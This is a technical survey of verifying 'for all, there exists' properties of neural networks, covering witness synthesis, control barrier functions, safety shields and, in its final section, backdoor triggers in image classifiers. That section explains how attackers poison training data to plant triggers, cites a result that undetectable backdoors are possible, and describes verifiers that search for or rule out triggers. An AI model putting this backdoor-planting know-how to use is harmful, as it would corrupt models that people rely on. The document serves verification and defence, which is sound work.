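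Chatterjee and colleagues avoid case distinctions by choosing the form of the witness in advance. Their tool, QuantiSAT, writes u as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and searches for coefficients that work for every x. For the lane example, we could try u = a + bx. The next offset is then linear on [−1, 0] and on [0, 1], so we only need to check x = −1, 0 and 1. At x = 1, the only possible correction is −1, so a + b = −1. The other conditions require a to be between −0.25 and 0. Setting a = 0 gives the familiar u = −x, and a = −0.25 gives u = −0.25 − 0.75x.

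In general, QuantiSAT removes "for all x" with Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, a linear inequality follows from a consistent list of others exactly when it is a sum of nonnegative multiples of those inequalities and of the trivial inequality 1 ≥ 0. The multipliers become additional unknowns, and an SMT solver looks for values of the multipliers and coefficients together. For nonlinear polynomials, QuantiSAT uses similar theorems from algebraic geometry instead.

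The authors tested the tools on 3,600 linear formulas with a limit of ten minutes each, and required them to produce witnesses:

| Tool | Allowed witnesses | Formulas solved | Solved by no other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantiSAT | Polynomials of degree 2 or less | 877 | 157 |
| Z3 | Polynomials of degree 2 or less | 593 | 2 |
| Z3 | Any function | 476 | 76 |
| cvc5 | Polynomials of degree 2 or less | 397 | 15 |

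Restricting the form of the witness made Z3 more successful overall but ruled out some witnesses. According to the paper, the 76 formulas that only unrestricted Z3 solved needed complicated witnesses, such as functions with many pieces. QuantiSAT cannot find a witness for the obstacle example however long it runs, because it searches only for single polynomials, which are continuous, and the example needs a discontinuous witness.

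### Training a network to be a witness

Training can produce much larger witnesses than these solvers can. Researchers first learned witnesses from data for Boolean formulas. *Manthan* (2020) learns candidate functions and repairs them using counterexamples. Its successor, described in *Engineering an Efficient Boolean Functional Synthesis Engine* (2021), found witnesses for 509 of 609 test formulas, compared with 356 for the original. *BNSynth* (2022), by Raja, Samuel and colleagues, applied neural networks to the same problem.

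For neural policies, the counterexample-guided loop trains each new candidate on the states collected so far. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes this pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier as unintuitive but surprisingly effective. The loop is not guaranteed to finish, since fixing the candidate at one state can break it at another.

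The form of the policy can determine whether training succeeds. Suppose we train a policy π(x) = −kx for the lane example. Only k = 1 works, because any smaller k fails at x = 1 and any larger k produces actions outside the allowed range. Gradient descent might reach k = 0.9997, which leaves an offset of 0.5003 at x = 1, and the verifier would reject it. With clip(−kx), every k from 1 to 2 works, because the policy reaches exactly −1 at x = 1. We can then train toward k = 1.5, where small errors in k are harmless.

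Even a correct policy may be hard to verify if the bounds on its output are loose. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) therefore recommends certified training, in which the verifier computes a bound on the worst violation over a whole region and training adjusts the weights to improve that bound. If the bound remains too loose, training continues on smaller pieces of the region. Unlike training on counterexamples alone, which only favours networks that do well on the samples, this favours networks that are easy to verify.

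*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses this approach to train barrier functions, which separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Once training converges, the function is valid by construction. Training took only a few passes through the data on most benchmarks, whereas FOSSIL, an earlier tool that alternates between training and verification, often needed many rounds of up to 1,000 passes each. Success still depended on the network's size, as the simplest network failed on one nonpolynomial system even after 10,000 passes.

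Language models can propose witnesses too, since the final check doesn't depend on where a proposal comes from. *LLM2Cert* (2026) asks a language model for functions that certify the behaviour of dynamical systems, and checks them with SMT solvers or the proof assistant Lean. It succeeded on 40 of 51 systems, while earlier methods together managed 19. Of those 19 results, four held only up to a small numerical tolerance and another four failed when rechecked exactly.

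Language models did less well on strategies for games that go on forever. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) used 433 specifications, each of which has a strategy that a finite-state machine can carry out. The conventional tool ltlsynt found strategies for 396 of them, with a limit of ten minutes each. GPT-5, a 2025 model, found 229 in one output format and 150 in another, with one attempt per specification. In the second format, 145 answers had syntax errors and only 48 were valid but wrong, so trouble with the notation explains part of the gap.

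*HyPOLE* (2026) and *SLICR* (2026) also train policies as witnesses, but for more complicated objects. In *HyPOLE* these are whole runs of a system, and in *SLICR* they are replies to an opponent's strategy.

### A neural witness for the power grid

Operating a power grid raises the ∀∃ question of whether, for every pattern of demand, there is a setting of the generators and voltages that meets the demand and respects all the limits. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks that map demand to such a setting. They used four test grids with 57 to 793 nodes and let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons.

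Training began with ordinary examples. After 50 passes through the data, the authors added penalties based on guaranteed bounds on the worst violations of the voltage and current limits, and after 300 passes they did the same for generator power. Then they used α,β-CROWN to find the smallest upper bound on the violation that it could certify. The verifier only gives yes-or-no results, so they tested whether the violation always stays below a given threshold and repeatedly halved the interval in which the smallest certifiable threshold could lie.

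For networks that output only the generator settings, the additional penalties reduced the certified worst violations of the generators' power limits by at least 55%. The certified worst violations of their voltage limits fell to at most 10% of nominal voltage, and to zero on the grid with 118 nodes. A 10% violation is still large, since operators usually keep voltages within 5% to 10% of nominal. Most violations on 5,000 random test cases had been minor, but the certified bounds were larger because they cover every pattern of demand in the range.

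These checks prove less than the original ∀∃ property, even where the certified violation is zero. One type of network outputs the generator settings, and a numerical solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state. Bound propagation cannot pass through this solver, so the verifier checks the generator limits but not the currents in the power lines. A second type of network predicts all the voltages directly, so the verifier can check every limit. But these voltages correspond to a slightly different demand from the input demand, and the authors accept an imbalance of up to 1% across the grid. The verifier can therefore bound how far the network is from being a witness function, without proving that the network is one.

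### When the witness has to be exact

The power grid illustrates a general difficulty with equations. A trained network π will almost never satisfy f(π(y)) = y exactly, so it will fail as a witness for surjectivity even if it comes very close. If f and π are continuous, an approximate witness can sometimes still prove an exact result. If a verifier proves that f(π(y)) is within δ of y for every y in a ball of radius r, then f produces every output in the ball of radius r − δ with the same center exactly.

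To see why, take a target t in the smaller ball and consider the function that maps y to t + y − f(π(y)). The difference y − f(π(y)) has length at most δ, so this function maps the larger ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the function maps some y to itself, and f(π(y)) = t for that y. Checking an approximate witness with an ordinary verifier therefore proves an exact ∀∃ property on a slightly smaller region.

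In some cases no witness is needed. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study blocks of the form x + f(LN(x)), which are common in language models. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector so that its entries have a fixed spread. Its output is bounded, and it is continuous if we include the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. So if f is continuous, the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M. For any target y, the function that maps x to y − f(LN(x)) then sends the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M into itself, so it has a fixed point. At that point x + f(LN(x)) = y, which means every y is an output of the block.

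Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that GPT-style transformers are surjective, meaning that every output, including harmful ones, can be produced by some input. Their proof gives no practical way to find an input that leads to a given output, and they stress that the search may be computationally infeasible. The inputs are also arbitrary vectors, whereas typed text can only produce vectors that correspond to words or parts of words.

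### Evidence that the property is false

Refuting a property requires finding a point, such as x = 1 in the lane example with the tighter goal of 0.4, and showing with a universal check that every action fails there. Failing to find a witness, even after long training, does not refute the property.

When a policy fails at some state, a second query can show whether the policy or the property is at fault. The query fixes that state and checks whether any action works there. If one does, it can serve as a new training example. If none does, the state refutes the property. With the goal of 0.4, for example, the policy π(x) = −x fails for all offsets above 0.8. Suppose the verifier returns 0.85. The second query finds that u = −1 works there, leaving an offset of 0.275. The property is false, but only offsets above 14/15 can refute it, so the search continues.

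To refute a property of the form ∃u ∀x, one needs a function that gives, for every u, an x that violates the property. This is called a Herbrand function, and it is a witness function for the negated property. *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that either a formula or its negation has witness functions, but not both. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) checks witness functions and Herbrand functions for Boolean formulas. Most of the formulas for which it could obtain either kind were false.

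One can train a network to provide refuting evidence, but it faces the same obstacles as a policy. The false lane property that a single correction u works for every offset x is an example. Against u = −1, the opponent can only win by making the next offset less than −0.5, and against u = 1, only by making it greater than 0.5. If the opponent's choice of x depended continuously on u, the next offset would be zero for some u in between, which would meet the goal. Every refuting strategy for this property must therefore be discontinuous.

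Witnesses for longer formulas combine fixed values and functions. For example, ∀x ∃u ∀w ∃u′ describes two steps of driving with a gust in between. Refuting it requires a starting state x₀ and a function ω that maps the first correction u to a gust. Given both, a verifier must show that the vehicle starting at x₀ fails for every u and u′ when the gust is ω(u), which is again a universal property.

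## Does every state of a controlled system have a safe action?

The lane example covered only one step, but a vehicle has to stay safe for as long as it drives. A state can have a safe action and still lead to a state that has none. A formula covering every future step would be endless, ∀x ∃u ∀w ∃u′ ∀w′ and so on. A control barrier function replaces this formula with one of the form ∀x ∃u. For many physical systems we can also eliminate the ∃u, because a simple expression gives the best action.

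### One condition for all future time

Many physical systems obey an equation of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes, f(x) is the drift without any action, and g(x) describes the effect of the action u. A control barrier function b assigns a number to each state. Let C be the set of states with b(x) ≥ 0. The function must meet two conditions:

- b(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
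- For every x with b(x) = 0, some allowed u gives ∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇b(x) gives the slope of b in each state variable, so the product in the second condition is the rate at which b changes. The state moves continuously, so it can leave C only through the edge, where b is zero and some action keeps b from decreasing. Under mild technical conditions, a system that starts anywhere in C can therefore stay in C forever. Control engineers call such a set control invariant.

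*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses a common variant that covers all of C. It allows b to fall, but no faster than α(b(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the maximum rate of fall decreases as the state gets closer to the edge.

Designing a barrier function from scratch means solving ∃b ∀x ∃u, where the first quantifier ranges over functions. With a disturbance w that the controller cannot see in advance, the problem becomes ∃b ∀x ∃u ∀w. In practice, people propose or train a candidate b, which leaves ∀x ∃u to verify.

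Consider a car that drives toward a wall at position p = 1. Its speed is v ≥ 0 and its acceleration is u, with |u| ≤ 1. At full braking it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, which suggests the barrier function

b = 1 − p − v²/2,

the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. Since p changes at rate v and v at rate u, b changes at rate −v − vu = −v(1 + u). Full braking, u = −1, makes this rate zero, so the condition holds.

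Suppose that worn brakes limit the car to |u| ≤ 0.9. The best possible rate is −0.1v, which is negative for every moving car, so the condition fails. The state p = 0.5, v = 1, which lies on the edge, is a counterexample. The car needs a distance of about 0.56 to stop, but only 0.5 is left.

A downhill slope that adds at most 0.1 to the acceleration has the same effect as the worn brakes. Whether the driver sees the slope before braking makes no difference, because u and w add separate terms to the rate and the goal is a single inequality. The order of action and disturbance mattered in the lane example with a gust because the offset had both an upper and a lower limit.

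### How the action disappears

Let c(x) = ∇b(x)·g(x), which has one entry cⱼ(x) for each component uⱼ of the action. The rate of change of b is then ∇b(x)·f(x) plus the sum of the terms cⱼ(x)uⱼ. If each uⱼ can vary independently between −Mⱼ and Mⱼ, the best choice is Mⱼ when cⱼ(x) is positive and −Mⱼ when it is negative. The barrier condition becomes

∀x with b(x) = 0: ∇b(x)·f(x) + M₁|c₁(x)| + … + Mₘ|cₘ(x)| ≥ 0.

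The only remaining quantifier is "for all", so this is a universal property. For the car, the drift term and c are both −v, which gives −v + Mv. This is zero for M = 1 and −0.1v for M = 0.9, as before.

The formula also provides a witness function, although this function may jump from one limit to the other where cⱼ changes sign. Refutations are easy to confirm, since evaluating the formula once at a state shows whether every action fails there.

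Some action sets are not boxes. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) uses Farkas' lemma, as QuantiSAT does, to handle any set defined by linear inequalities. The lemma turns "every action fails at x" into "some nonnegative multiples of the inequalities at x add up to a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1", so the search for a refuting state has only "there exists" quantifiers. For the car with worn brakes, the goal is vu ≤ −v and the relevant limit is −u ≤ 0.9. Adding v times the limit to the goal gives 0 ≤ −0.1v, which is impossible for a moving car.

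If the actions have no limits, any state with nonzero c(x) has a safe action, because a large enough action can outweigh the drift. A refuting state must then have c(x) = 0 and a drift that lowers b.

These shortcuts depend on the action entering the equation linearly. They fail for a learned model that passes u through ReLUs, and they usually fail for systems that move in discrete steps. In discrete time the condition is ∀x ∈ C ∃u: b(N(x, u)) ≥ 0, so the action passes through both the model and the barrier function. For example, to keep the lane vehicle within 0.5 of the middle, b(N(x, u)) would be 0.5 − |g(x) + u|, where g(x) is again the offset without steering. The best correction is u = −g(x), which normally lies inside the allowed range rather than at either end. These cases still need the exact methods, bounds or witness functions of the previous sections.

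### Reaching a target

A control Lyapunov function V shows that a controller can bring the system to a target state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must satisfy

∀x other than the target ∃u: ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) < 0.

The same elimination works for ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and V = x². The rate of change of V is 2x(x + u), and the best action reduces it to 2x² − 2|x|. This is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, so the controller can bring all these states to zero. For |x| ≥ 1, the drift is at least as strong as the controller.

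The rate approaches zero close to the target, so even small errors in a verifier's bounds prevent a proof there. A small neighbourhood of the target therefore needs a separate argument.

### Barrier functions with kinks

Braking distance gives a barrier function for the car, but few systems have such an obvious candidate, so researchers train neural networks to serve as barrier functions. If the network uses ReLUs, the barrier function b has no gradient at the kinks where its linear pieces meet. These kinks can make b invalid, but random tests almost never hit them because they have zero volume.

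Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, for which C is a diamond. The system is

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u. Wherever the gradient exists, c(x) is 1 or −1, so some action works. But consider the top corner, (0, 1). Just to its right, keeping b from falling requires u to be about −5 or less, and just to its left, about 5 or more. At the corner itself, x₂ rises at rate 5 whatever the action, so the state leaves the diamond. In fact x₂ keeps rising from every state in the diamond with x₂ > 1/5, so none of these states can stay inside.

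At a kink, the exact condition is that some action moves the state into an adjoining linear region without lowering b there. A verifier must therefore check each linear region that the edge of C crosses, and also the places where several regions meet.

Corners that point outward, like those of the diamond, make a safe action harder to find because the action has to satisfy several pieces at once. Inward corners avoid this problem because, when b is the larger of two valid barrier functions, an action that keeps either one from falling is enough. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) uses this for systems with piecewise linear dynamics. The method solves several convex optimisation problems, each of which yields an invariant set, and takes the maximum of their barrier functions. This maximum certifies the union of the sets with almost no extra computation.

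### Exact verification of ReLU barrier functions

The 2023 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues divides the state space into small cubes and uses bound propagation to find those that may contain part of the edge. It then uses interval bounds to find the possible activation patterns in each cube, and linear programs to discard the patterns that never occur on the edge. For each remaining region and each intersection of regions, it solves a nonlinear optimisation problem to search for a state where every action fails.

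The algorithm took a little over three hours to verify a network with two layers of 64 neurons in a problem with three state variables, where an aircraft must avoid a tree trunk. In a problem with six state variables, where a spacecraft approaches another, it took almost four hours on a network with layers of 32 neurons, which had 207,405 regions along the edge. The general solvers dReal and Z3 did not finish within six hours on any of the aircraft networks.

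*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of regions by adding a training penalty when nearby states on the edge have different activation patterns. For one spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, this cut the regions on the edge from 6,371 to 627, while C still covered as much of the safe region. SEEV runs this training inside a counterexample-guided loop.

SEEV's verifier also avoids the grid of cubes, by finding one region on the edge and moving from neighbour to neighbour until it has visited every region there. At the kinks it tries quick tests first. For example, if the drift alone raises b in every adjoining region, doing nothing is a safe action. On a benchmark with eight state variables and no action to choose, SEEV took 22 seconds on a network with four layers of 16 neurons, while the 2023 algorithm had not finished after three hours.

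*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue et al., 2025) avoids checking intersections, but only for systems whose controller is already fixed. The velocity is then a continuous function of the state. If it keeps b from falling throughout a region, it also does so on the region's border, so the verifier can check the regions one at a time. Where n regions meet at a point, this avoids checking up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. The argument fails when the action can be chosen freely, because two neighbouring regions may each have a suitable action without sharing one, as happens at the top of the diamond.

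Their method can also prove that a barrier function is invalid, which they describe as a first for ReLU barrier functions. Some earlier work treats the derivative of ReLU as a step function even at zero, and they argue that this shortcut does not rigorously prove invariance. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, from 2024, uses the shortcut to compute its bounds quickly.

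### Bounds for smooth barrier functions

Networks with smooth activations such as tanh have no kinks, but there are no linear regions to enumerate either. Vertovec and colleagues instead bound the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one for each layer, and every entry depends on the state. If two factors r and s have lower bounds r₀ and s₀, then (r − r₀)(s − s₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

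rs ≥ r₀s + s₀r − r₀s₀.

The right-hand side is linear in r and s. Repeating this step layer by layer gives linear bounds on the gradient, and the same method bounds the gradient's product with the drift. The verifier divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and splits a piece along its longest edge if the bounds there are inconclusive.

On a benchmark with two state variables and a network of two 64-neuron layers, this took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 for dReal. The method also handled a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables and a free action. That took 36 minutes and required about three million pieces.

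However, the paper's bound on the action term contains a mistake. On a piece where the coefficient c lies between c₀ and c₁ and the action between −M and M, the paper bounds the best value of cu from below by the larger of −c₀M and c₀M, which is wrong when c₀ is negative. For example, if c ranges from −1 to 1 and M = 1, the formula gives 1, but the true value is 0 at a state where c = 0. A sound bound fixes one action for the whole piece and pairs it with the worst coefficient, which gives the largest of c₀M, −c₁M and 0. The cart-pole result and one other depend on this term, so they are proofs only if the released software computes it differently from the paper.

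*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tightens the gradient bounds further. Its method, LightCROWN, uses the known shape of functions such as tanh where earlier methods relied on looser linear bounds.

The table shows some of the larger networks for which these methods gave a definite result. The groups used different computers, so the times are only roughly comparable.

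| Method | State variables | Free action? | Barrier network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 3 | Yes | ReLU, 2 layers of 64 | 11,749 s |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 6 | Yes | ReLU, layers of 32 | 13,906 s |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 (SEEV) | 6 | Yes | ReLU, 4 layers of 8 | 60 s |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 (SEEV) | 8 | No | ReLU, 4 layers of 16 | 22 s |
| Ren and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | No | ReLU, 2 layers of 96 | 19,686 s |
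| Ren and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | No | ReLU, 2 layers of 12 | 31,113 s |
| Vertovec and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | No | tanh, layers of 128, 256 and 128 | 145 s |
| Vertovec and colleagues, 2025 | 4 | Yes, with the doubtful bound | tanh, 2 layers of 64 | 2,147 s |

These networks are far smaller than the image classifiers in the verifiers' contest. A barrier condition has to hold along the entire boundary of C, not just in a small region around one image, as a robustness property does. Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that the number of state variables affected the running time most.

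Methods based on bounds can also fail to verify a valid barrier function. For the car with |u| ≤ 1, the best rate of change of b is exactly zero everywhere on the edge, which leaves no margin for error. An engineer could choose the more cautious function 1 − p − v²/1.8 instead. Full braking then raises b at rate v/9, so the only state on the edge without a margin is the one where the car stands still at the wall.

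### Three ways to prove that a controller is safe

A verified barrier function shows that safe actions exist, but not that a particular neural policy chooses them. There are three main ways to obtain a safe controller, and a failed check means something different in each.

| What the verifier checks | How long the guarantee lasts | What a real counterexample shows |
|---|---|---|
| Some action satisfies the barrier condition | Forever | This barrier function is invalid, but another may work |
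| One neural policy keeps the system safe | A fixed number of steps, or forever with a barrier function | This policy fails, but another may work |
| The policy stays inside a proved set of permitted actions | Forever | The policy takes an action that the proof does not cover, though it may be safe |

The first route leaves the policy free. At run time, a safety filter can replace an unsafe action with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition. Zhang and colleagues showed the advantage of a free policy in 2023, when they gave dReal a barrier function b for the aircraft together with a fixed steering rule, and dReal reported a violation. At the state in question, the rule made b fall at a rate of 1.30. Without any steering, b would have risen slightly, so the rule caused the violation. Their own method, which allows any action, verified b.

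The second route is to verify the feedback loop formed by the system and one policy. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires the system to reach a goal within T steps from every starting state, and to avoid unsafe states on the way, whatever small disturbances occur. This property has the form "for every start there exists a time", but because there are only finitely many times, the second quantifier can be written as an "or" over them.

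Some earlier tools compute a set containing all possible states after each step. This is fast, but the sets grow too large because the tools don't preserve how the variables depend on each other. Others encode all the steps as one optimisation problem, which is more precise but too slow for large networks. CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, combines T copies of the policy with linear bounds on the physics in a single graph, then applies bound propagation and branch and bound to the whole graph. It can split the problem on the sign of a ReLU's input or on the range of a state variable at any step. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but the guarantee still covers only T steps.

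*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) takes the third route with a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are permitted in each state. A person uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the system stays safe forever if the controller only takes permitted actions. The network verifier then only has to check that the policy's action is permitted in every relevant state.

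The car shows what an envelope looks like. Suppose that the controller picks a new acceleration u every T seconds. Since b falls at rate (1 + u)v, it falls by (1 + u)d in total, where d is the distance the car covers before the next decision. An action is therefore permitted if

(1 + u)d ≤ b.

Full braking is always permitted, because it makes the left side zero. With T = 0.1, p = 0.4 and v = 1, b is 0.1. Coasting covers a distance of 0.1, which lowers b to 0, so it is only just permitted. Accelerating at u = 1 would lower b by 0.21, so it is not permitted. If a policy obeys this rule in every state with b ≥ 0, b never becomes negative and the car never hits the wall.

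Here, whoever writes the envelope handles "there exists" by naming a safe action, full braking. The KeYmaera X proof covers every permitted action, so by itself it would also hold for a rule that permits nothing. The network check rules out such a rule, because if the policy's action is always permitted, a permitted action always exists.

The rule for the car multiplies u by d, which depends on u and v, so the property is polynomial and standard verifiers cannot handle it. Teuber and colleagues built a second tool, Mosaic, for such properties. It replaces the polynomials with linear approximations and passes the resulting queries to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic runs an exact solver on the surrounding region where the network is linear to check whether the counterexample is real. Mosaic is sound and complete for networks with piecewise linear activations.

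The case studies cover cruise control, steering under uncertainty and airborne collision avoidance. The collision avoidance study proves safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and lists all the regions with counterexamples in others. The method requires someone to first understand the physics well enough to prove an envelope safe.

### When no safe action exists

A failed barrier condition does not prove that the system is unsafe. With worn brakes, the function 1 − p − v²/2 fails, but 1 − p − v²/1.8 is a valid barrier function for a smaller set of states. To show that no controller can keep the system safe, one must find a starting state or a series of disturbances for which every possible sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state.

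Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for such evidence. A shield is a component that corrects a learned policy's actions when they would break a rule. If the rules contradict each other, no shield can enforce them, and the designers need to know why. In one example, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the shield answers with a whole number y, under two rules:

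- If x < 2, the next y must be greater than 1.
- If x ≥ 2, the current y must be less than x.

The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2. The first move requires the next y to be at least 2, and the second requires the same y to be less than 2.

To find this explanation, the method writes out k steps of the rules and checks whether there is a sequence of environment moves for which every possible response breaks the rules. This is an ∃∀ question. No such sequence exists for k = 1, but for k = 2 a solver returns the moves 1 and 2. Any such sequence proves that no shield exists.

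Sometimes the environment can win only by reacting to the shield's choices. If the rule is that y must differ from the next x, the environment can win by copying y. No sequence of x values fixed in advance is certain to win, because the shield might choose y values that differ from it. Finding a strategy that reacts requires more quantifier alternations, such as ∃∀∃∀. Rodríguez and colleagues' search for these conditional strategies is complete up to the chosen number of steps.

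They can solve the formulas directly by quantifier elimination, or first replace comparisons such as x < 2 with true-or-false variables and add a formula that records which combinations of their values the shield can still achieve. When x = 2, for instance, the shield can make either y > 1 or y < x true, but not both. Solvers for Boolean formulas with quantifiers can then do the search, and each round is certain to finish.

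The limit on the number of steps matters for physical systems too. The car with worn brakes at p = 0.5 and v = 1 will hit the wall whatever the driver does, but only after about 0.76 time units. If each step lasts 0.1, the formula must cover eight steps to prove this. With seven, the car can still be short of the wall, so the search does not flag the state as unsafe even though a crash is certain.

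## Is there one trigger, or one set of features, that fixes the output for every input?

A controller can choose a different action for each state, but some attacks on classifiers have to make a single choice that works everywhere. To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker stamps a small pattern, called a trigger, on some of the training images and changes their labels to a target label c. The trained network behaves normally on clean images but answers c when the trigger appears. To find out whether a network has such a weakness, one has to decide

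∃t ∈ T ∀x ∈ X: f(x with t stamped on it) = c.

Some explanations of a network's decisions raise the similar question of whether a few features of an input determine the output, whatever values the other features have.

### One change for all inputs

An ordinary robustness check considers one image at a time, so the attacker can tailor the change to that image. Even if every image fails its own check, there may be no trigger that works on all of them. Suppose the trigger is a single pixel with a value t between 0 and 1. The network mislabels one image only when t is above 0.6 and another only when t is below 0.4. Both images fail their robustness checks, but no value of t makes the network mislabel both.

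If a check proves that no pattern in T can make the network output c on a particular image, then no pattern in T can be a trigger for any set of images that includes it.

### Why finding triggers is a second-level problem

The trigger question is Σ₂-complete when the trigger's pixels take values from a finite list, such as black and white. Wurm's hardness proof starts from a standard Σ₂-complete problem: given m clauses, are there truth values of X₁, …, Xₙ for which no truth values of Y₁, …, Yₖ satisfy every clause?

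The network in the proof takes the X's from the trigger patch and the Y's from the rest of the image. It counts the satisfied clauses and outputs c if the count is below m − ½. If the trigger encodes suitable X's, the count is at most m − 1 on every image, so the network always outputs c. With any other trigger, the count reaches m on some image, and the network outputs a different label. Grey pixels outside the patch don't change this, because rounding them to black or white never lowers the count.

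Grey pixels inside the patch can act as triggers even when black and white ones cannot. For example, both truth values satisfy the single clause "u or not u", so neither a black nor a white pixel is a trigger. At the value ½, however, the network treats both u and its negation as false, so the count is 0 and the network outputs c for every image. Wurm suggests that this may explain some false alarms from detectors that search over continuous pixel values and reconstruct triggers nobody planted. But in this example the value 127/255 also works, and any 8-bit image can contain it, so the explanation is more plausible for triggers with only a few possible values.

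Wurm leaves open whether the continuous version is also Σ₂-hard. We can show that it is by using the penalty from the safe-action question. We change the network so that it never outputs c when a patch pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and treats lower values as fully false and higher values as fully true. Grey pixels then no longer help the attacker, and the rest of the proof works as before. Since Wurm shows that the continuous version is in Σ₂, it is Σ₂-complete too.

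Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Their result concerns networks that an attacker builds in a particular way, while Wurm's concerns the hardest cases among all networks, so neither result implies or contradicts the other.

### Which inputs count as "every input"?

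Taken literally, "every input" includes every possible array of pixels. Most of these are noise, and a trigger that fails on noise can still fool the network on every real photograph. Nobody has a formula that describes all real photographs, so tools usually work with a finite sample x₁, …, xₙ and ask

∃t: f(x₁ with t) = c and … and f(xₙ with t) = c.

The finite "and" replaces ∀x, leaving only one quantifier. An ordinary verifier can in principle decide the question by running n copies of the network that share t. For ReLU networks, the problem drops from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to NP.

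If no trigger works on the whole sample, none works on any larger set that includes it. But a trigger that fools the network on 95% of photographs has only a 0.6% chance of working on all of 100 random ones, so checking for a trigger that works on the whole sample would probably miss it. Useful guarantees therefore limit any trigger's success rate.

### Early methods for small patches

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) combines proofs about small samples with a statistical test. If a trigger has success rate θ, it works on all K images of a random set with probability θᴷ. At most a share 1 − θᴷ of such sets can then be free of triggers, which is 41% for θ = 0.9 and K = 5. The procedure draws random sets and tries to prove that each is free of triggers. If the share of proved sets is clearly above 41%, it concludes that no trigger has a success rate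 of 90% or more. For one small network, this took 95 sets for the target label 0 and 188 for the label 2. The conclusion is statistical, with the test's error probabilities set at 1%.

To check one set of images, the program tries every position of a 3×3 patch. For each image, bound propagation gives linear conditions that the nine unknown pixels of any successful trigger must meet. If the conditions for the whole set contradict each other, no trigger in that position works on every image. Otherwise, the program searches for a working trigger by numerical optimisation. If it finds none, the position remains undecided.

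Pham and Sun tested the method on 51 networks that classify handwritten digits. Most had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, but one had layers of 1,024. The first experiment used up to 100 images per network and omitted the statistical test. For 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target label, the program proved that no trigger worked on all the images. The full procedure was slower, and they ran it on only six small networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it cleared three of them for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. On another network, which they had trained on clean data, the program found two triggers with success rates of at least 80%. The property doesn't distinguish a planted backdoor from an accidental weakness.

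They also poisoned 45 networks with a white square and recovered the exact square from 33. The poisoning had failed in the other 12, so the program found every working backdoor. However, they gave the program only images on which the planted trigger worked. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger could not select images this way.

In the same year, *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues) used ordinary verifiers for the search. The method allows a trigger to fail on up to k images in a test set. Any such trigger must work on at least one of any k + 1 images, so the method needs only k + 1 starting images. For each one, it uses a verifier to find patch values that produce the target label, then tries those values on the rest of the test set. If the values fail on more than k images, the method excludes those values and runs the verifier again.

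Each round excludes only one combination of values out of infinitely many, so the search needs a time limit. The published algorithm treats a timeout as proof that the patch cannot work. Its verdict "poisoning free" is therefore a proof only if no search timed out.

The experiments tested how well the method finds triggers, not whether it can prove their absence. Sun and colleagues set k so high that a trigger had to work on only one image. The four triggers they found for handwritten digits still had success rates of about 95% to 97% on the small poisoned networks where they were found. The rates were 40% to 81% on two larger convolutional networks trained on the same poisoned data. For traffic signs, one search took 85 minutes and found a trigger that made the network classify over 30% of the test images as "turn right", one of 43 possible labels.

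### Small changes to the whole image

More recent work studies universal perturbations, which add the same change δ to every image, with each entry of δ at most ε in size. The attacker usually wants any wrong label rather than a particular one. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) measures robustness by the smallest γ for which no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer on more than a fraction γ of all inputs. Verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the network's accuracy on a sample of inputs under the worst shared perturbation.

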